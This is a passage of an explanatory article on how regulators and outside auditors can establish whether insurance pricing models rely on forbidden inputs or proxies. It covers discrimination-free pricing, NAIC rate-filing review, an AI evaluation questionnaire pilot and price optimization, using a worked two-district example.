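# How Outside Auditors Can Establish Which Inputs an Opaque Model Relies On

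## What it means for a model to rely on an input

A predictive model turns facts about a case, called its inputs, into a number or a decision. An insurer's model takes a driver's age, car and address and returns a premium; a lender's takes an income and a repayment history and returns a credit score. Machine-learning engineers call inputs features, and insurers call the ones they price with rating variables. The law prohibits the use of some inputs. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) cites a 2004 European directive that bars insurers from using gender as a rating variable, and a Colorado statute, Senate Bill 21-169, that prohibits unfair discrimination in insurance on grounds that include race, religion and disability.

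The people who check whether companies comply are usually outsiders, such as regulators or academics. They often cannot read the model, either because the company keeps it secret or because it has too many parts to follow by eye. They want to know which inputs the model relies on, but "relies" can be meant in two senses. In the narrow sense, a model relies on an input if changing that input changes the output. In the wider sense, it relies on an input if it uses the information that input carries, even if the information reaches it through other inputs.

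So a company that tells its regulator "our model does not use race" could mean any of these:

1. *Absence*: race is not among the model's inputs.
2. *No effect*: changing a person's recorded race, and nothing else, leaves the output unchanged.
3. *No proxy*: no permitted input stands in for race.
4. *Equal outcomes*: the outputs do not differ between racial groups.

People often confuse these claims, usually by inferring one of the others from absence. A field that never enters the model cannot affect its output, but a field can also enter the model and have no effect. For example, an insurer may include a customer's sex in a model that, once fitted, gives it no weight. Neither absence nor lack of effect establishes whether the model relies on proxies or what outcomes it produces.

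### Two districts

A small invented case makes the difference concrete. An insurer covers two groups of people, A and B. Members of group A cost it 100 a year on average and members of group B cost it 200, wherever they live. They live in two equally large districts. Group B makes up 80% of South and 20% of North. The law forbids pricing by group, so the insurer deletes the group column and fits a model that receives only the district. The model finds the average cost in each place:

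$$\text{South: } 0.8 \times 200 + 0.2 \times 100 = 180, \qquad \text{North: } 0.2 \times 200 + 0.8 \times 100 = 120.$$

The absence claim is true of this model, and so is the no-effect claim. The no-proxy claim is false. Living in South costs the insurer nothing extra, and the whole difference of 60 is there because the district is a clue to the group. Equal outcomes fail too: members of group B pay 168 on average and members of group A pay 132. (Spare a thought for the member of group A who lives in South and pays 180 to insure a risk of 100.)

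Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give the standard vocabulary for this situation. Write $Y$ for a customer's claims, $X$ for the permitted inputs and $D$ for the protected trait, meaning the characteristic on which the law forbids decisions to rest. They define three prices. The best-estimate price uses everything:

$$\mu(x,d) = E[Y \mid X=x, D=d].$$

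The unawareness price drops the trait:

$$\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X=x] = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(D=d \mid X=x).$$

The right-hand side is where the trouble sits. Even with $D$ gone from the inputs, the price is still an average of the group-specific prices, and the weights are the chances that a person with inputs $x$ belongs to each group. Nobody has to compute those chances or intend anything by them; ordinary model fitting produces them. The discrimination-free price keeps the group-specific prices and replaces the weights with a fixed set, $P^*$, that is the same for every customer:

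$$h^*(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d).$$

With equal weights on A and B, the three prices in the two districts are as follows.

| Customer | Best-estimate | Unawareness | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, North | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Group B, North | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Group A, South | 100 | 180 | 150 |
| Group B, South | 200 | 180 | 150 |

The insurer had to know each person's group to work out the last column. Lindholm and colleagues stress this point, which is awkward for any law that discourages companies from collecting the trait.

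Auditors mostly make such comparisons by regression, which fits a formula that predicts one number from others. Fitting one to the claims in the example, with district as the only input, gives cost = 120 + 60 × South, where South is 1 for a customer who lives there and 0 for anyone else. The coefficient of South, 60, is the difference in predicted cost between two customers who differ by one unit in that input and match on every other input in the formula. Adding the group as an input gives cost = 100 + 0 × South + 100 × B. The district's coefficient drops from 60 to 0, although the customers and claims are the same, because a coefficient always depends on what else is in the formula. The coefficient-shift test uses such drops to look for proxies. Real claims are noisy, so software also reports a standard error for each coefficient, which estimates how far the coefficient would typically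 move with a fresh sample of customers.

### When an input is a proxy

A proxy is a permitted input that has some or all of its effect because it carries information about a forbidden trait. Correlation with the trait is not enough. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) also requires that the best-estimate price differ between groups for people whose permitted inputs are the same. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a motor insurer with detailed records of how its customers drive. Men and women may drive differently, so the records correlate with sex. But if the records already account for everything that sex could predict about accidents, guessing a driver's sex from them adds nothing to the price, and the records are not a proxy for sex.

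Most inputs that raise suspicion both predict the outcome directly and act as proxies for a protected trait. The 2022 paper contrasts native language, which in some places tracks race closely and has little to do with claims, with diabetes, which predicts medical costs directly but is also more common in some ethnic groups. Deleting diabetes from a health insurer's model would discard useful information about cost. The aim is to keep it in the model and remove only the part of its effect that comes from serving as a proxy for ethnicity.

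Abootalebi and colleagues separate the two parts by computing the price from two profiles, one supplying the inputs for the cost prediction and the other supplying the inputs for guessing the trait. Changing only the first profile gives the direct effect of an input, and changing only the second gives its proxy effect. Suppose that South has worse roads and everybody who lives there costs 50 more. The unawareness prices become 230 and 120, and 50 of the 110 difference is the direct effect of the roads. The other 60 is the proxy effect, because group B's share is 60 percentage points higher in South and a member of B costs 100 more than a member of A (0.6 × 100 = 60).

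Proxy effects vary a good deal in size in practice, so an auditor can't safely assume in advance that they are large or small. Abootalebi and colleagues tried their method on two insurance datasets and found systematic but weak gender-related effects. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) analysed a real dataset in which ethnicity was the protected trait and found substantial effects for one ethnic group.

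An auditor can also miss a proxy effect. Suppose instead that South is the safer district and everybody there costs 60 less to insure. Group A now costs 40 in South and 100 in North, and group B costs 140 in South and 200 in North. The unawareness price is 120 in both districts, so both groups pay the same, and an auditor who moves a customer from one district to the other sees no change. But the discrimination-free prices are 90 in South and 150 in North. South's lower risk justifies a discount of 60, which the insurer doesn't give because most people there belong to group B.

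Whether that counts as proxy discrimination depends on the definition, and the same four people have published two that give different results. The 2024 paper compares the price with the one the insurer would compute if the groups were spread evenly over the districts. In South the two prices are 120 and 90, so the tariff does discriminate by proxy under this definition. The 2026 paper measures how far a price lies from a set of acceptable prices, and the set includes any flat price, so the same tariff scores zero. The 2024 definition looks safer for an audit, since it detects the 30 that customers in South overpay. Auditors have to state in the report which definition they used.

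*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) treats "free from discrimination" as a kind of no-effect claim. It requires that the price not change when the trait is changed slightly in the model of losses. This test is stricter than changing the trait only as an input to the pricing model, because a price calculated from permitted inputs alone can still fail if the losses behind it respond to the trait.

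### Why equal outcomes is a separate question

Lindholm and colleagues showed by counterexample in the 2024 paper that a model without proxies can still treat groups unequally, and that equal treatment doesn't prove there are no proxies. In the bad-roads version of the two districts, the discrimination-free prices are 200 in South and 150 in North. These prices have no proxy effect left in them, but members of group B still pay 190 on average against 160 for group A, because more of them live near the bad roads. In the safer-South version, both groups pay a flat price of 120, even though that price contains a proxy effect.

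Statisticians define "outcomes do not differ" in several ways. Demographic parity requires prices to be independent of the trait. Equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same claims. Predictive parity requires claims to be independent of the trait among people who pay the same price. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which the trait has no bearing on claims once the permitted inputs are known, so the obvious price has no reason to use the trait. That price still fails all three criteria. The 2024 paper contains a price that satisfies all three while using the trait openly. It subtracts the trait from a correlated input, leaving only the part of the input that is unrelated to the trait. This price meets the equal-outcomes claim but not the claims of absence and no effect.

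The result also depends on which amounts are compared. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) measures the effect on a group as the gap between what its members pay and what they would pay at their own individual risk price. By this measure, the original unawareness prices disadvantage group A rather than group B. Group B pays 36 more than group A but 32 less than it costs, while group A pays 32 more than it costs. An insurer's lawyer and a consumer advocate can therefore use correct numbers from the same tariff to support opposite conclusions. The discrimination-free price increases the subsidy from 32 to 50. The standard actuarial objection to this is that customers who pay well above their cost have a reason to leave.

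Real quotes also show that one of these claims can hold without another. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) tested whether the published quotes of 34 car insurers in Illinois were equal across groups after accounting for legitimate risk factors, a criterion called conditional demographic parity. All 34 insurers failed, with quotes between $34 and $158 a year higher in zip codes with mostly minority residents than in white zip codes of comparable risk. A separate test for proxies found a shift large enough to flag in only 16 of them, so 18 insurers failed the first test but not the second. The data describe zip codes and estimate race from them, and the paper offers the results as an illustration of its method, so they should not be read as a finding against any particular company.

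### The choice of weights

The discrimination-free price depends on the weights $P^*$, which the definition barely constrains. In the two districts, a weight of $w$ on group B gives a price of $100 + 100w$ everywhere, so any price from 100 to 200 is "discrimination-free" for some choice of $w$. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls the insurer's own customer mix the most natural option, which here means equal weights and a price of 150. A regulator might prefer the mix of the whole country. If group B were 30% of the country, the price would fall to 130, and the insurer, whose customers cost 150 on average, would lose an average of 20 per customer. Hansen and colleagues note that, in general, changing the reference population changes both the measured effect on each group and which adjustments balance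 out.

In that example the weights change only the overall level. Usually they also change the differences between customers, which matters more to an auditor. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* works through an invented health portfolio in which 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers are women, and women claim more often than men. A model without gender predicts 0.229 claims for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker. Averaging over the portfolio's actual gender split gives 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking was due to gender. The remaining surcharge for smokers depends on the weights, because the gap between women and men is wider among smokers. It is about 0.007 claims with all the weight on men and 0.027 with all of it on women.

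Weighting by the portfolio's actual share of women, 44.8%, also predicts too few claims in this case, 110.77 in total against the 112 that occurred. Lindholm and colleagues show that raising the share to 48.3% closes the gap, as would a flat or proportional surcharge. All of these choices are defensible. If an auditor lets the company pick the weights after seeing the results, the company partly decides the verdict, so the weights belong in the test plan.

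Sometimes no choice of weights works. If one school admits only girls and another only boys, there is no data on what a male graduate of the first or a female graduate of the second would cost, so the formula lacks the figures it needs to take an average. The simple remedy is to drop schooling from the inputs. The alternative is to make an assumption about those graduates' costs that no data can check.

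### Inputs that exploit the person

Suspect inputs include both protected traits and information about how much a person will put up with, such as predicted willingness to pay, a low chance of shopping around, and signs of confusion or distress. Insurers can measure some of this information quite directly. Lindholm and colleagues describe companies that randomly vary renewal prices for some customers, watch who leaves, and set later prices to maximize profit, a practice known as price optimization.

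The same four claims apply to willingness to pay. A company may keep the willingness-to-pay score out of its pricing model (absence) and still set prices by how many years a customer has stayed, which carries much the same information (a proxy). The law forbids using a protected trait even though it may well predict cost, whereas willingness to pay is suspect because it has nothing to do with cost. The sign that a model relies on it is therefore a price that differs from expected cost for no cost-related reason.

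The two kinds can also interact. Suppose the insurer adopts the discrimination-free price of 150, then adds 15 in South because people there have fewer competitors to choose from. Group B now pays 162 on average and group A pays 153, even though the cost model is no more discriminatory than before. Huang and Hooker cite research that found this pattern in general, so they audit the prices customers face.

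### What an auditor can reach

Which of these claims an outsider can test depends on access. There are roughly three levels, and each usually includes the ones before it.

With *outputs only*, the auditor submits cases and records the answers. If the system is deterministic (the same case always gets the same answer), two cases that differ only in the forbidden input but get different answers are enough to refute the no-effect claim. Confirming the claim is harder, because the input might matter only in untested cases. If the application form never asks for the trait, the auditor has no field to change. The auditor also can't establish that the input is absent, since a company can look up facts about an applicant that the auditor never entered. The auditor can test for equal outcomes if they know, or can estimate, who belongs to which group. Outputs can raise a suspicion about proxies, but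 the auditor needs cost data from another source to establish a finding.

With *documents and data*, the auditor also receives the company's description of the model, its list of inputs and the records behind it. The auditor can then check whether an input is absent, at least according to the company's list. If the records include both claims and the trait, the auditor can also calculate all three prices, test properly for proxies and compare outcomes for the company's actual customers.

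With *the model itself*, the auditor can inspect the inputs directly and run as many cases as the budget allows, and so reliably establish that an input is absent or has no effect. Access to the model helps less with proxies. The model in the two-district example consists of two numbers, 180 and 120, and even a perfect copy would not show whether South is expensive because of its roads or because of who lives there. To find out, the auditor needs data on claims and group membership.

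So data on the trait is the scarce resource at every level, and actuaries have started to look for ways around the shortage. Lindholm and colleagues train a multi-task network on a portfolio in which only some customers have disclosed the trait. Zhang and colleagues leave scrambled data on the trait with a trusted third party, so that the insurer can obtain discrimination-free prices without holding anyone's true answer.

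## Reading the documents an insurer or developer must file

In the United States, individual states regulate insurers, and most states require them to file their prices with supporting evidence. This rate filing is often the first document about a model that an outsider can read. An auditor can learn from it which inputs the company declares and how much each one changes the price. It is much harder to find out whether an input is a proxy, because regulators don't usually ask for the data that would show it.

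### One filing from submission to decision

Insurers submit filings through SERFF, the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing. Every US jurisdiction has a licence for it, but regulators can see only their own state's filings. Depending on the state, an insurer may have to wait for approval before charging new prices, or it may start charging them as soon as it files, or even before. The law usually requires that rates not be inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory.

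The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, wrote a white paper on judging models against these laws, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. NAIC members gave the paper final approval in April 2021, and NAIC (2025) attached it to a draft *Model Review Manual* for the staff who help states with reviews.

Suppose the insurer from the two-district example files its model in a state that requires prior approval. Like most models behind US car and home insurance prices when the NAIC wrote its paper, this one is a generalized linear model (GLM). A GLM adds up a contribution from each input and then converts the total into a prediction. Insurers commonly convert with a logarithm, so that each input multiplies the price:

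$$\log(\text{expected cost}) = \log 120 + 0.405 \times \text{South}.$$

Since $e^{0.405}$ is about 1.5, the filing contains a base price of 120 and a factor of 1.5 for customers in South, who pay 180.

The state's reviewer reads this and sends the insurer questions, which regulators call objections. The obvious question here is why South costs 50% more. The insurer replies with its claims records, which show average costs of 180 in South and 120 in North. This answer is true and is the kind the law calls for, since the price difference matches a difference in expected losses. The reviewer could reasonably approve the filing. If the records had shown a smaller difference, the state could have disapproved the filing, or the insurer could have withdrawn it and refiled with a lower factor. But the reviewer doesn't learn from this exchange that the extra 60 comes entirely from who lives in South.

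### What reviewers ask about an input

The white paper contains a long list of "information elements", which are things a reviewer may want to know about a GLM. The NAIC reckons that insurers should already have more than half of them on file. It ranks each one by importance:

- *Level 1* is what a reviewer needs to begin.
- *Level 2* is what a reviewer needs to continue with all but the most basic models.
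- *Level 3* is for concerns that the first two levels have not resolved.
- *Level 4* covers the basic building blocks of the model, for cases where the reviewer seriously suspects that the rates break the law.

The ranking keeps the work manageable, but a reviewer who sees nothing odd at the start may never reach the later levels. For example, comparing the insurer's data with outside reports is a Level 4 item, because the NAIC assumes that companies audit their own records. Most reviews therefore accept the data without making that comparison.

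The list of inputs and their sources is at Level 1. The insurer should name every data element it took from each source and explain how it checked outside data for accuracy and completeness. "Third-party consumer data" is too vague an answer, since it could cover anything from roof age to shopping habits. Even a good list supports only the absence claim, and only as far as the reviewer trusts the list.

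The reviewer also needs to know how the insurer processed each input before giving it to the model. For example, an insurer might file "distance from the city centre" in two bands, with the boundary exactly where South begins. The name suggests a fact about traffic, but the input records the district. If the insurer treats "no answer" as its own category, the model can charge more to people who tend to leave that field blank. If the insurer says only that it grouped the values "using actuarial judgment", the reviewer cannot reproduce the input. A good answer gives the boundaries, the reason for them and the treatment of missing values.

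A filing should report standard errors with its coefficients. The white paper warns that a GLM in effect treats its data as fully credible, however few customers there are. Suppose the standard error of South's 0.405 is 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the factor then runs from about 1.36 to 1.65, and South is clearly the more expensive district. If the standard error were 0.30, the interval would run from 0.83 to 2.70, and the insurer couldn't say which district costs more. A filing that gives only the factor of 1.5 looks the same in both cases. A small standard error only makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. South would still be a proxy even if an insurer had ten million customers and could estimate the coefficient almost perfectly.

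The final factor an insurer charges may also differ from the one its model produced. According to the white paper, insurers often adjust the raw output. If our insurer files 1.6 instead of 1.5, customers in South pay 192, and the model does not support the last 12. The insurer may have a good reason for the increase, or it may be charging more because people in South rarely shop around. The best-known American dispute over price optimization, about an Allstate filing, concerned a gap of this kind. So reviewers should ask for the modelled and final factors side by side, with a reason for each difference.

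A table of correlations among the inputs shows which ones carry overlapping information and could therefore substitute for an input the insurer deleted. In the two districts, however, the correlation that matters is the 0.6 between living in South and belonging to group B. The table can't include it because the insurer deleted the group column before fitting the model. The white paper touches on this problem at Level 1, where it advises reviewers to find out how the insurer verified that outside data lacks "obvious correlation to protected classes". An insurer might reply that its vendor certifies the data as compliant, but reviewers still wouldn't know how the vendor checked. A useful reply would give the size of the correlation and the source of the data on the protected trait.

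Vendor scores can hide an input completely. Suppose our insurer drops the district and buys a "household stability score" that a vendor calculates from customers' addresses. The filed list of inputs no longer includes geography. At Level 1, the white paper calls for the variables behind any score and the sources of their data, and for reviewers to examine the score in the same way as the main model. If the insurer answers that the formula is proprietary, the reviewer can't even confirm that a forbidden input is absent.

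An input can also enter twice, once openly and once inside a score. Suppose the filing lists a factor of 1.2 for the South district, and the score applies a further factor of 1.25 to people who live there. A reader who looks only at the listed factor would think the difference between the districts is 20%, when it is 50%. The white paper includes an item on such overlaps, mainly because of the risk of double-counting, but the filer's answer is just as useful for measuring reliance. Another item lets reviewers examine a score less strictly if their state has already approved it. The NAIC adds that an earlier approval guarantees nothing. This caution is sensible, because the earlier reviewer may never have considered proxies.

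Finally, a reviewer may want to know *why* an input should predict losses. "Customers in South have more claims" just repeats the correlation. "South has worse roads" is better, because a reviewer can check it against police records of collisions and reject it if the roads turn out to be the same. The white paper lists guidance on judging such explanations as outside its scope, along with guidance on how to tell whether an input is a "proxy for a protected class" and how to identify disparate impact, meaning a practice that falls more heavily on one group whatever its purpose.

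### When the model is made of trees

All this assumes a GLM, where anyone with the table of factors can work out a price by hand. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer lives in South and whether the car is over ten years old. Insurers who use trees usually combine hundreds of them. Such a model has no coefficient for South, because living there may raise the price of insuring an old car and lower the price of insuring a new one. The NAIC acknowledges that some of its items don't apply to models other than GLMs, and that not all such models produce the usual tests of statistical significance.

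Reviewers then have to ask for substitutes, such as importance scores, which measure how much each input contributed to the trees' accuracy, or plots of how the average prediction moves as one input changes. Both are easier to misread than a coefficient. An importance score doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, and when two inputs carry the same information, the trees may use either one, so each can look less important than the information they share. A reviewer can learn very little about who pays more from a ranked list of importance scores alone. The NAIC has adopted appendices for other types of model, but when it drafted the manual, its checklist of documents states must collect still covered only GLMs.

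### What NAIC staff leave to the states

Many state insurance departments have no actuary of their own, so they can ask the NAIC's staff to review a model for free. Staff reply within two business days with a date, send the state a confidential report, and reserve two slots for reviewing the insurer's answers to objections. If important questions remain after the second of these reviews, the state arranges a call with the company. Because staff are few, the manual limits their work to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors in ten or more states, with exceptions for unusual cases. No state gets more than two initial reviews a month.

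According to the manual, NAIC staff who review a model don't write objections to the company or recommend that a state accept or reject the model or any variable in it. They also don't run a separate analysis to find correlations with unlawful characteristics or to assess disparate impact.

The NAIC has no regulatory authority, so it makes sense for it to leave decisions to the states, but it has less reason to leave them the statistics. It could measure once how a widely used vendor score correlates with race, and every state could use the result. Instead, each state has to find its own data on race and someone to analyse it. Colorado has gone further than most and written its own testing rules, but the states that turn to the NAIC often have no actuary. A clean NAIC report on a model is not evidence about proxies, because the reviewers did not look for them.

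### A questionnaire about all of an insurer's AI

Rate filings cover prices, but insurers also use models to target advertising, flag fraud and handle claims. An NAIC working group drew up a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to find out about these other uses. In summer 2026 the group renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Regulators can send it to an insurer during an examination or as a separate inquiry.

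It has four parts, called exhibits. The table follows version 5.0, which NAIC (2026) released at the end of August, and shows how the two-district insurer could truthfully fill it in.

| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | The two-district insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of AI systems and models in each area of the business, and their uses | One GLM with direct consumer impact, for setting rates |
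| B | Its programme for governing AI, as a narrative or a checklist | A written programme, with page references |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, including how the company tests it | Version, purpose, date of last test, description of accuracy checks |
| D | Types of data in its models, and where the data came from | "Geocoding": internal source. "Age, Gender, Ethnicity/Race": blank |

Exhibits A and B cover governance, so they show a regulator how many models there are and who is responsible for them, but not what any model relies on. Exhibit C is more relevant because it covers how the insurer tests a model's outputs for unfair discrimination. But the insurer can describe its tests without reporting any results, and it also sets the criteria for which models count as high-risk. Under the instructions, it must take into account materiality, which the supplement defines as a sum of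 money large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. A proxy effect may not show up in that measure at all. In the two districts, the prices with the proxy effect and the discrimination-free prices both average 150, so the insurer's income is the same either way.

Only Exhibit D bears directly on reliance. It lists 24 types of data, among them crime statistics, education level and the demographics of a customer's zip code, plus a last row for anything the regulator wants to add. The list gives an auditor who suspects a proxy good places to look. But insurers don't have to report how much any of the data matters to the output, so the exhibit can support only the absence claim. Age, gender and ethnicity share a single row, even though many insurers may lawfully use age. No row covers a customer's predicted willingness to pay. Version 5.0 does include price optimization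 and customer retention models among its examples of how insurers use AI, so a regulator concerned about them could find them in Exhibit A and add them to the last row of Exhibit D.

Exhibit D can make an insurer that tries to remove proxy effects look worse than one that ignores them. It covers the data a company uses to train and test its models, so an insurer that collected ethnicity to remove proxy effects would have to fill in the ethnicity row, while one that ignored the problem would leave it blank. Regulators would have to carefully read the column explaining how the model uses each type of data before drawing any conclusion from a filled or empty row.

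Documents can be weak evidence even about governance. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates the financial strength of insurers, told the working group that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. The answer Imsirovic hears most consistently from insurers is that a human is in the loop, and they mostly say so in conversation rather than in writing.

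### The pilot

Twelve states began trying out the questionnaire in March 2026 and planned to finish in September: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their regulators met nearly every week, and each state could add or change questions. Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it out on its own (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026).

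The results that the NAIC had published by the end of August are about the questionnaire rather than the models. Insurers had trouble with its terms, so version 5.0 distinguishes an "AI system" from an "AI model" and explains materiality at more length. Regulators also found that they had only implied some requests, and version 5.0 includes an explicit request for an inventory of the company's models. These changes are sensible, but they don't show whether any regulator discovered a forbidden input or a proxy through the questionnaire, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

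The working group planned to hold two more rounds of comment and then vote on a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists that meeting for November 14–17 in Dallas.

### The insurers' objections

Insurers object partly to the scope of the questionnaire. In July 2026 the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, asked the working group to leave out GLMs and other models with a transparent structure. It cited an analysis by the European insurance regulator EIOPA, which found that the risks of such models come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from their structure. The ACLI also asked the group to drop Exhibit D as burdensome and of little regulatory value, or at least to limit it to high-risk systems.

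These two requests are hard to reconcile. The two-district model is about as transparent as a model can be, yet it is entirely a proxy. The problem lies in what the district reveals about the customer, so ACLI is right that the model's structure is not to blame. But that is a reason to ask insurers about their data, as the questionnaire does in Exhibit D.

Version 5.0 keeps both. It gives GLMs their own columns in Exhibit A and warns that they are "not without risk of causing unfair discrimination". Exhibit D has one fewer column, and regulators may now tailor it to the line of business. ACLI got more of what it wanted on other points. Version 5.0 defines "AI model", as the association had asked, and no longer lists legal and compliance work among the areas insurers must report on.

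Trade secrets are another worry. According to February 2026 meeting minutes quoted in the law firm Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, regulators said before the pilot began that states "will leverage their exam authority" to keep companies' answers confidential. In July ACLI asked for the questionnaire to spell out this protection, and version 5.0 states that answers will be held confidential in line with each state's authority. Rate filings get less protection. The white paper warns insurers that a filing may become public, depending on state law, although it says many details about a model will probably count as trade secrets. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid with regulators, but it also prevents academics and journalists from checking the regulators' work, so they will usually have to test the model from outside.

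The industry also complains that regulators are creating standards with no basis in law. This complaint goes back at least to December 2023, when the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that told insurers to test for bias. ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text* quotes Erin Collins of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), who objected that bias is "not the standard of law in insurance" and that the test should remain whether rates are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A regulator replied that the bulletin only interprets existing law.

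NAMIC's objection to the word "bias" is reasonable, because the word could refer to a proxy effect or to unequal outcomes. A model can have either one without the other, so an insurer told to test for bias doesn't know which test to run. But "unfairly discriminatory" doesn't solve the problem either, since a reviewer could approve the two-district filing under that standard.

Regulators defend the questionnaire in a similar way. Version 5.0 states that its governance questions create no new requirements. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* reported that Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, described the questionnaire as optional for regulators. However, Foley & Lardner note that a state could make participation mandatory for insurers. According to minutes published by NAIC (2025), regulators met in September 2025 to decide whether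 to pursue a model law, which states could then enact, or wait for feedback from the pilot.

Some pilot states are now acting on their own. In November 2026, California asked insurers for information about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Connecticut would go beyond collecting documents. It has proposed ongoing tests of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims, and insurers would need a way to halt any action an AI system takes without authorization, according to Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (December 4, 2026).

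## Checking that each input serves the stated purpose

An auditor who knows which inputs a company declares still has to check what each one is for. Insurers nearly always justify charging two customers different prices by saying that one costs more to insure. Actuarial justification is the evidence that a difference in price reflects a difference in expected losses and expenses. If an input affects the price and the insurer can't produce that evidence, the input probably serves another purpose, such as charging more to customers who will accept higher prices.

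### The legal test

States require this evidence under the rule against unfairly discriminatory rates. The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) quotes two of the NAIC's model laws, which treat rates as unfairly discriminatory when differences in price "fail to reflect equitably" how customers differ in expected losses and expenses, with some leeway for practical limitations. Michigan's statute, reprinted in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 1013* (2026), is more specific about proof. It requires a reasonable classification system, sound actuarial principles where they apply, and actual and credible statistics on losses and expenses. For new coverages and classifications, an insurer may rely on the losses and expenses it reasonably anticipates.

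Both laws compare one price with another. Let $P$ be the price a customer pays and $C$ the price that expected claims, expenses and a reasonable profit would support, which actuaries call the indicated price. Two customers pass the test if

$$P_1 - P_2 = C_1 - C_2, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad P_1 - C_1 = P_2 - C_2.$$

The gap between price and indicated price should be about the same for everyone. If the gap is large for everyone, the rates may be excessive, which is a separate violation. If the gap rises or falls with some input, that input is affecting the price for a reason other than cost.

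For example, two customers in North might each have expected claims of 120. One is new, and the insurer pays an agent 6 for bringing in the business. The other has been with the company for ten years. Leaving profit aside, the indicated prices are 126 and 120, but the insurer charges the new customer 120 and the old one 132. An auditor who looked only at the prices would see a difference of 12. However, the new customer pays 6 less than the indicated price and the old one pays 12 more, so the old customer is 18 worse off, relative to the new one, than cost would justify. The Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026) gives this practice as its example of price optimization: charging loyal customers more because they seldom shop around. The agent's 6 is a legitimate reason for a difference, since, as Insurance Journal's *Price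 Optimization and Insurance* (2026) points out, two customers with identical risks can cost an insurer different amounts to serve.

The indicated price is only an estimate, and regulators accept some departure from it. In the South filing, a standard error of 0.05 gave a 95% interval of 1.36 to 1.65 for the district's factor. If the insurer may use any value in that interval, it can charge anywhere from 163 to 198 in South and call the price cost-based. It could choose 198 because customers there rarely leave. The 2015 paper raises but does not answer the question of whether regulators should treat an indication as a single figure or as any value in the interval.

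### Price optimization

Here, price optimization means moving a price away from expected cost based on predictions of how the customer will react to it. The NAIC found no widely accepted definition, and those it collected vary by source. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, describes adding models of customer demand to the usual models of cost. Earnix, which sells the software, describes a statistical technique for finding a rating plan that better fits the competitive environment. Ohio's regulator describes charging each customer the highest price the market will bear, for reasons unrelated to risk.

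An insurer can therefore deny using price optimization and be right under one definition and wrong under another. The NAIC's task force declined to choose. It listed four practices that it considers unfairly discriminatory under any definition:

- using price elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly customers react to a change in price;
- using a customer's propensity to shop for insurance;
- adjusting prices for retention (the chance that a customer stays) at an individual level;
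- using a policyholder's propensity to ask questions or file complaints.

Maryland's regulator had described a model that uses a customer's past complaints to set prices. A customer who has complained is less likely to accept a price increase, so the insurer charges that customer less than one with the same risk who has not complained.

Towers Watson, another software vendor, distinguishes three types of optimization, and an auditor would find each in a different place. *Ratebook optimization* adjusts factors already in the rating plan. The insurer that filed a factor of 1.6 for South instead of the modelled 1.5 may have done this, and an auditor would look for it in the gap between the two. *Hybrid optimization* applies a new factor, taken from a demand model, to the cost-based price. *Individual optimization* builds each customer's price directly from cost and demand, so there may be no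 table of factors to read.

Insurers say the criticism applies only to the individual type. The Casualty Actuarial Society adds, correctly, that under ratebook optimization two people with the same risk profile still pay the same, but everyone in South still pays 12 too much. "Same risk profile" is also an unreliable standard, because the NAIC defines the profile by the characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan. If an insurer added a retention score to the plan, customers with different scores would no longer have the same profile. Comparing customers with the same expected cost is safer.

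Regulators objected mainly that optimization breaks the link between price and cost. Consumer advocates also argued that it would hurt poor and minority customers most, since in their view these customers shop around less. The evidence on that was mixed. In a poll by the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, 68% of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, versus 61% of those with incomes above $100,000. The Insurance Research Council found that 21% of households with incomes under $20,000 had shopped in the past year, versus 26% of those at $100,000 or more. An auditor can apply the cost test without settling this question, because a surcharge for loyalty fails the test regardless of which customers pay it.

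### The defence that capping is ordinary practice

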